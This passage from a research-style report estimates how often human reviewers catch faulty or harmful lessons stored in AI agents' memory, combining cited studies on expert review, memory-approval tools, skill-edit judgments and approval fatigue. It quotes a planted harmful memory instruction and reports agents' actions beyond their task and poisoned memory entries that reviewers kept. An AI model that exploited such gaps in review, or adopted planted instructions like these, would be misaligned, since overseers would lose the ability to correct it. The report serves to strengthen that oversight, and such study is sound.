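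That reviewer might try to save the useful half of the lesson by deleting its second sentence. The remaining sentence, "The security scan takes 40 minutes", is true and contains no advice, but the experiments on harmless memories suggest that it could still make the agent more likely to skip the scan. Adding "Run it before every change" might prevent this, but the reviewer can't be sure from reading either version. The team could find out by giving the agent a few dozen small changes to make with each version, and with no lesson, and counting how often it runs the scan.

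## Tests of people reviewing agent memory, and an estimate of what they catch

A few researchers have asked people to review what an agent has stored or proposes to change. Their experiments are closer to memory review than anything in the code review literature, but none counted the faulty lessons that people approved during their ordinary work. Any estimate of what a reviewer would catch therefore has to combine these experiments with findings on code and rely on guesses for some inputs.

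### Experts correcting a learned memory

Nguyen, Desai and colleagues (2025), in *VerificAgent*, tested expert review at Microsoft. Their agents used Word, Excel and PowerPoint in a web browser by looking at the screen and clicking. An agent started with advice from experts and practised on 50 tasks. After each task, a language model compared the agent's actions with its plan and updated a list of lessons. Experts then reviewed the finished list, with suggestions from an AI tool, and corrected or deleted the wrong entries. The agent used the corrected list on new tasks and could not change it.

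Many of the errors were small mistakes about the software. One lesson recommended Ctrl+Shift+L for adding bullet points, which doesn't work. Another recommended pressing Alt to reach the menus, which works in desktop PowerPoint but not in the browser. Neither lesson's wording would make a reviewer suspicious, but an expert with PowerPoint open could test both in seconds.

An OpenAI model completed 9 of 36 PowerPoint tasks (25%) without memory, 17 (47.2%) with the learned memory and apparently 19 (just over 50%) with the corrected memory. The experts' corrections therefore added about two tasks, a difference that chance could easily produce. The larger gain, from 9 tasks to 17, came from the experts' initial advice and the learned lessons together. A smaller model's success rate on Excel tasks rose from 0% to 40%, but there were only ten of them.

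Nguyen and colleagues also sorted the failures by cause. For the OpenAI model, their percentages correspond to 41 failed tasks with the uncorrected memory, 16 of which they blamed on missing or wrong knowledge. With the corrected memory, 36 tasks failed. If the experts had fixed all the knowledge problems, we might have expected a drop of more than five, although some of those tasks may then have failed for other reasons, such as a wrong click.

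We can't tell from the analysis which happened, because the researchers counted the corrected memory as free of knowledge problems "by definition". If the experts missed an error and a task failed because of it, the researchers would have classified the failure as a planning or execution problem.

### Thirteen harmful entries

In a separate test, the researchers gave the agent 60 harmful instructions and checked whether each one ended up in its memory. Automatic filters stopped 47 of them, and human reviewers removed the other 13. One of the 13 was "Never ask permission before deleting old file versions", and another was to run certain services with maximum privileges. Both are obviously harmful, so a reviewer could reject them without seeing the task record or knowing much about the software.

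A perfect score on 13 entries is good but leaves a lot of room for error. If reviewers catch a share *p* of such entries, and each entry is independent of the others, they will catch all 13 with probability *p*^13. That probability falls to 5% at:

0.05^(1/13) = 0.79

The true detection rate could therefore be as low as about 79% (one-sided 95% bound). The paper gives no false-alarm rate, so the reviewers may also have thrown away useful lessons.

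The test may also have missed some harmful entries. It counted an instruction as stored only if the memory contained it with at most two single-character changes. But the system summarises what it learns before storing it, so a harmful instruction could have been stored in different words and not counted.

The researchers also measured how fast experienced reviewers worked, using ten memories with 50 entries each. Checking a memory in a spreadsheet took about 60 minutes, or 72 seconds per entry. With a tool that highlighted phrases likely to be wrong and let reviewers accept or edit an entry with one click, it took about 7 minutes, or 8.4 seconds per entry.

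The speed test did not measure how many errors reviewers missed with either method. The highlighting may have led them straight to the errors, or it may have encouraged them to skip everything else. Skipping is a concern because developers who started from a GPT-4 code review tended to stay with the lines it had flagged. A reviewer can also rarely test a lesson in 8.4 seconds, though that is enough time to read most of them.

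### Developers approving memory edits

In *MemoSync*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) built a coding agent that asks developers to approve changes to its memory before each piece of work. Developers see new lessons drawn from the conversation, lessons from other projects that might be useful, and existing lessons that seem outdated, repeated or in conflict. They can accept, edit or dismiss each proposal and choose whether it applies to the current session, the whole project or all of their work. The system also shows which lessons the agent plans to use and afterwards checks whether the agent followed them.

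The researchers compared this system with two common alternatives. In one, the agent updated its memory automatically. In the other, the developer and the agent could both edit a text file. Each system had 44 participants, all with experience of AI coding assistants, who built parts of two rental websites over four sessions.

| | MemoSync | Automatic memory | Shared text file |
|---|---|---|---|
| How well the stored text matched what participants wanted | 88.0% | 77.6% | 66.2% |
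| Score for the finished websites | 59.8% | 47.7% | 51.1% |
| Average number of times participants inspected the memory | 70.3 | 7.3 | 8.7 |
| Average number of approvals, edits and other changes | 25.3 | Less than 1 | Less than 1 |

Participants who used MemoSync did far more reviewing but did not report a higher workload. This is encouraging for having people approve memory edits, but the participants were paid and used the system for only about two hours.

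The 88.0% figure comes from asking participants how closely each stored entry matched what they wanted the agent to remember. A developer who believed the invoice lesson would want the agent to store it and would rate it a perfect match. The researchers planted no faulty lessons, so their results can't show what share of wrong entries participants caught.

When the researchers also considered where each lesson applied, MemoSync's average match fell to 69.0%, and its lead over automatic memory was small enough to be due to chance. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the two websites were similar enough that lessons from one could be used on the other without many problems. Still, the result is a sign that people can approve a correctly worded lesson but let it apply too broadly.

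It is also hard to credit the approval step for the better websites, because participants with MemoSync were already ahead in the first session, when the agent had little memory to review. Choosing which lessons to use and checking afterwards whether the agent followed them may have helped as much as approving edits.

Before building MemoSync, the researchers interviewed 12 developers who regularly used coding agents. Eleven rarely inspected individual memory entries, and one opened an agent's memory during the interview and found more than a thousand lines. All 12 wanted the agent to ask before storing anything. But when nine developers used MemoSync on their own projects for a week, some wanted fewer confirmations, so people may be less keen to approve every edit once they have to do it. One thought the agent should store a simple preference about naming variables without asking.

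### Students judging edits to agent skills

The most informative experiment on detection used agent skills, which are reusable instructions, sometimes with code, that an agent stores and revises. A skill is usually longer than a lesson, but an edit to either can help with one task and break another. In *Self-Regression-Test*, Yi, Qian and colleagues (2026) asked 18 software engineering students to judge 60 edits each. Half of the edits were harmful because they made a skill too narrow, replaced a tool with an unsuitable one or removed a step that the skill needed.

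Students saw some edits only as a diff. For other edits, they also saw either records of three earlier runs or a set of automatic tests and their results. The false-alarm figures below are calculated from the rates of correct answers, because the paper's own false-alarm figures don't fit its other results.

| What students saw | Harmful edits caught | Harmless edits wrongly flagged | Median time per edit |
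|---|---|---|---|
| Diff only | 57% | 48% | 95 seconds |
| Diff and three earlier runs | 68% | 34% | 83 seconds |
| Diff and automatic tests | 85% | 16% | 61 seconds |

The students caught 57% of harmful edits from a diff, but they wrongly flagged so many harmless ones that they did only slightly better than guessing. Someone who flipped a coin would catch 50% of the harmful edits and wrongly flag 50% of the harmless ones. The students took more than a minute and a half over each decision, so careless reading is unlikely to be the whole explanation. The diff often didn't contain enough information to tell a good edit from a bad one.

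Adding information made the students faster and more accurate. Longer task records therefore don't necessarily slow review, although these students saw only three runs and knew they were there to help.

The test results helped most, but the students may have added little to them. The automatic system caught 89% of harmful edits and wrongly rejected 8% of harmless ones on the larger set from which the researchers drew the students' examples. People who saw its tests did slightly worse than the system alone. It may be better to rely on tests for the faults they can detect and have people look for the others.

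These percentages look less comfortable when most edits are sound. Yi and colleagues also examined 204 changes to skills that a public project had accepted over a year. At least 23 of them, or 11%, broke something and needed a later fix. Suppose that 11 of every 100 proposed edits are faulty and that reviewers perform as the students did:

| What reviewers see | Faulty edits caught, out of 11 | Sound edits wrongly flagged, out of 89 |
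|---|---|---|
| Diff only | 6 | 43 |
| Diff and automatic tests | 9 | 14 |

A team that discarded every edit its reviewers flagged when reading a diff would lose about seven sound edits for every faulty one it stopped. In practice, reviewers who see fewer faults would probably flag fewer edits of both kinds, so the team would lose fewer sound edits but miss more faulty ones.

### Whether anyone reads the edit

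The students read every edit because that was their task. In ordinary use, some edits never reach a person, and people approve others without reading them. By April 2026, people were reviewing 68% of code changes at the company that doubled its output, and they commented on 31% of the changes they reviewed.

People who use agents already see many approval requests, because agents often ask before running a command or changing a file. Software practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) described clicking through familiar prompts and sometimes skipping review when short of time. The paper warns that repeated approvals may come from habit or fatigue, so a system should not treat them as a sign of the user's preferences.

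Some users turn off the approval prompts. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems with agents' access to files, and in 80 of them the agent's actions had been approved automatically. Some of these users had accepted the risk because they would otherwise have had to answer hundreds of prompts in a session. In 31 reports, some of them among the 80, the prompt showed a command without making clear what it would do to the user's files.

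Optional review gets even less use. On *Habermolt* (2026), a platform where AI agents take part in discussions for their users, people can correct what their agent has said on their behalf, but most never do. If a memory system only lets people inspect lessons after it stores them, we should expect people to read a very small share of them.

### How to estimate the share caught

A reviewer can catch a faulty lesson only if it reaches them, they read it, the screen shows enough to reveal the fault, and they notice it. This gives a simple estimate:

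share caught = share reaching a person × share actually read × share of faults visible × detection rate for visible faults

Each share applies only to the faults left after the previous step. For example, if 100 faulty lessons arrive and 68 reach a person, the second share is the proportion of those 68 that the person reads. The inputs below come from different groups of people and different kinds of work, so the results are rough.

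The share of visible faults is the hardest to estimate, because it depends on both what the screen shows and the reviewer. Lessons that are too general have often lost their limits before a person sees them, and a reviewer who sees only the memory cannot tell what is missing. In *Knowing the User Is Not Knowing What We Established*, one personal agent kept the limits on only 4% to 11% of the stored proposals that originally had them.

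A similar problem arises when people approve actions one at a time, because an action that breaks no rule can complete a series that does. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) reports a study in which 80 volunteers approved or refused an agent's actions using one of four screens. The conventional screen left out the earlier actions, which someone would need to see to recognise the series.

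The table gives a low and a high value for each input. The low values are for busy reviewers who see little more than the lesson. The high values are for a system that holds every edit for approval, shows where it came from and sends it to a suitable reviewer.

| Input | Low | High | Where the values come from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share reaching a person | 68% | 100% | Low: review coverage at He and colleagues' company. High: assumes that every edit needs approval |
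| Share actually read | 31% | 90% | Low: share of that company's reviews with a comment, a rough substitute for reading. High: assumed |
| Visible, openly harmful | 90% | 100% | Assumed, because the wording itself asks for the harm |
| Visible, too general | 30% | 80% | Assumed. The high value requires the source record |
| Visible, changing the agent's aims | 30% | 80% | Assumed. The high value requires a reviewer who knows the team's standards |
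| Detected, openly harmful | 79% | 100% | The 13 entries in Nguyen and colleagues' test, with the lower bound as the low value |
| Detected, too general | 35% | 85% | Low: planted faults in Baum and colleagues' larger code changes. High: assumed, so that 80% × 85% equals the 68% that Yi and colleagues' students caught with earlier runs |
| Detected, changing the agent's aims | 12% | 54% | Security faults in Braz and colleagues' experiment, without and with an instruction to look for them |

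The 85% is higher than the students' 68% because the 68% is a share of all harmful edits, including any whose faults the students had no way to see. Using it as the detection rate for visible faults would count the invisible ones twice. The 68% is also a rough guide because the edits they reviewed made skills too narrow rather than too general.

For lessons that change what the agent aims at, such as the scan lesson, the calculation is:

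low: 0.68 × 0.31 × 0.30 × 0.12 = 0.008

high: 1.00 × 0.90 × 0.80 × 0.54 = 0.39

The next table gives the results for all three kinds. The last column assumes that every edit reaches someone who reads it.

| Kind of faulty lesson | Share caught, low to high | Share caught if a person reads every edit |
|---|---|---|
| Openly harmful | 15% to 90% | 71% to 100% |
| Too general | 2% to 61% | 11% to 68% |
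| Changing what the agent aims at | 1% to 39% | 4% to 43% |

### How far to trust the estimate

These ranges aren't confidence intervals. The low figures are pessimistic because they assume that everything goes badly at once. A reviewer who approves an edit without comment may have read it carefully, so the true share of edits that people read could be well above 31%. The high figures may be too generous because they rely on experiments in which people met far more faults than they would at work, and people tend to miss more when faults are rare.

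The difference between openly harmful lessons and the other two kinds is probably more reliable than any single percentage. It depends partly on the assumed values for visibility, but reviewers can recognize an openly harmful lesson from its wording, which is often not true of the other two kinds.

In two studies, people judged an agent's behaviour or memory directly, which provides a rough check. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), people who had to approve an agent's actions allowed 96 of the 238 that went beyond its task, so they stopped about 60%. In the study's other two conditions, people allowed 46% and 67% of such actions. A lesson is probably harder to judge than a single action, because the reviewer has to imagine the actions it will lead to. In Zou, Liang and colleagues (2026), *From Attack Success to Attack Severity*,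 reviewers who did not know which memory entries were harmful kept 80.4% of the harmful entries and 88.7% of the clean ones. This suggests that even people who judge every entry may stop only about a fifth of the harmful ones.

The formula also helps to compare possible improvements. Starting from the low case for lessons like the scan lesson, suppose that a team makes these changes:

| Change | Share caught |
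|---|---|
| None | 0.8% |
| Add an instruction to look for this kind of fault | 3.4% |
| Have a person read every edit | 3.6% |
| Make both of these changes | 16% |
| Make both and use reviewers who know the team's standards | 43% |

Making only one of these changes leaves the share of faults caught low, because most faults still get past the other steps. Reviewers can't apply even an excellent checklist to an edit they never read, and they will catch few faults that they have no way to recognise, however carefully they read. The instruction is the easiest of the three to add, but a team that adds only that should not expect to catch many more lessons like this one.

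Even the 43% depends on an experiment with two planted security faults in code. A reviewer who knows the company's scanning rule might reject the scan lesson nearly every time, which would bring the figure closer to 80%, the share of faults assumed to be visible. Reviewers could catch a subtler lesson much less often. A team could replace these guesses with its own numbers by planting test lessons.

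### The time needed for 100 lessons

At the two speeds that Nguyen and colleagues measured, reviewing 100 entries would take:

with highlighting: 100 × 8.4 seconds = 14 minutes

with a spreadsheet: 100 × 72 seconds = 2 hours

At the speed they worked, the students who judged skills from a diff would need more than two and a half hours to review 100 edits, or about an hour and 40 minutes with the automatic tests. A reviewer who spent five minutes checking each lesson against the software or asking a colleague would need more than eight hours.

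At the two speeds measured in the *VerificAgent* test, the developer whose agents produce about 87 lessons a month could review them in about 12 minutes with highlighting, or an hour and three quarters without it. One person could manage either. Agents that run all day would be harder to keep up with. Nguyen and colleagues warn that a deployed assistant could generate thousands of memory events a day, and reviewing even 1,000 entries would take 2 hours and 20 minutes with highlighting, or 20 hours without it.

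A team with 100 lessons to approve will approve whatever the reviewer doesn't reject, and the agent will start using all of it. The number of faults the reviewer misses therefore matters more than the number found per hour, unless the time saved by a faster method goes into checking the riskiest lessons again. The fast method would find more faults per hour even if it caught only an eighth as many in total.

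### Adding reviewers

A second reviewer may catch what the first one misses. If each of *k* reviewers has a chance *p* of catching a fault, and they do so independently, the chance that at least one of them catches it is:

1 − (1 − p)^k

With *p* at 39%, the high estimate for lessons that change the agent's aims, this gives 63% for two reviewers and 77% for three. These figures are too high because the reviewers are not independent at every step. An edit that bypasses review reaches none of them, and if the screen leaves out the information that would reveal a fault, it leaves it out for everyone. The formula should therefore apply only to reading and detection:

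share caught = share reaching people × share visible × (1 − (1 − share read × detection rate)^k)

For two reviewers in the high case:

1.00 × 0.80 × (1 − (1 − 0.90 × 0.54)²) = 0.59

Adding more reviewers could not raise the share caught above 80%, because no reviewer can see the other 20% of the faults. In the low case, a second reviewer raises the share only from 0.8% to 1.5%.

Two reviewers from the same team do not read edits or detect problems fully independently. They are likely to be busy at the same time and to share blind spots, and each may approve quickly because they expect the other to be careful. In Porter and colleagues' code inspections, two reviewers found far more defects than one, but four found no more than two.

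A second reviewer with different knowledge, such as someone who maintains the billing service, can catch more faults than the formula predicts, because that knowledge increases the share of faults that are visible. Adding reviewers who know the same things doesn't change that share.

Extra reviewers also reject more sound lessons if any one of them can block an edit. The students who saw only a diff wrongly flagged 48% of harmless edits. Two independent reviewers with that false-alarm rate would block 73% of them:

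1 − (1 − 0.48)² = 0.73

With the automatic tests, the figure would rise from 16% to 29%. If the reviewers disagree, it would therefore be better to hold the lesson and try it on a few test tasks than to discard it. This would take some computing time, but a sound lesson might then be kept even if one reviewer wrongly rejected it.
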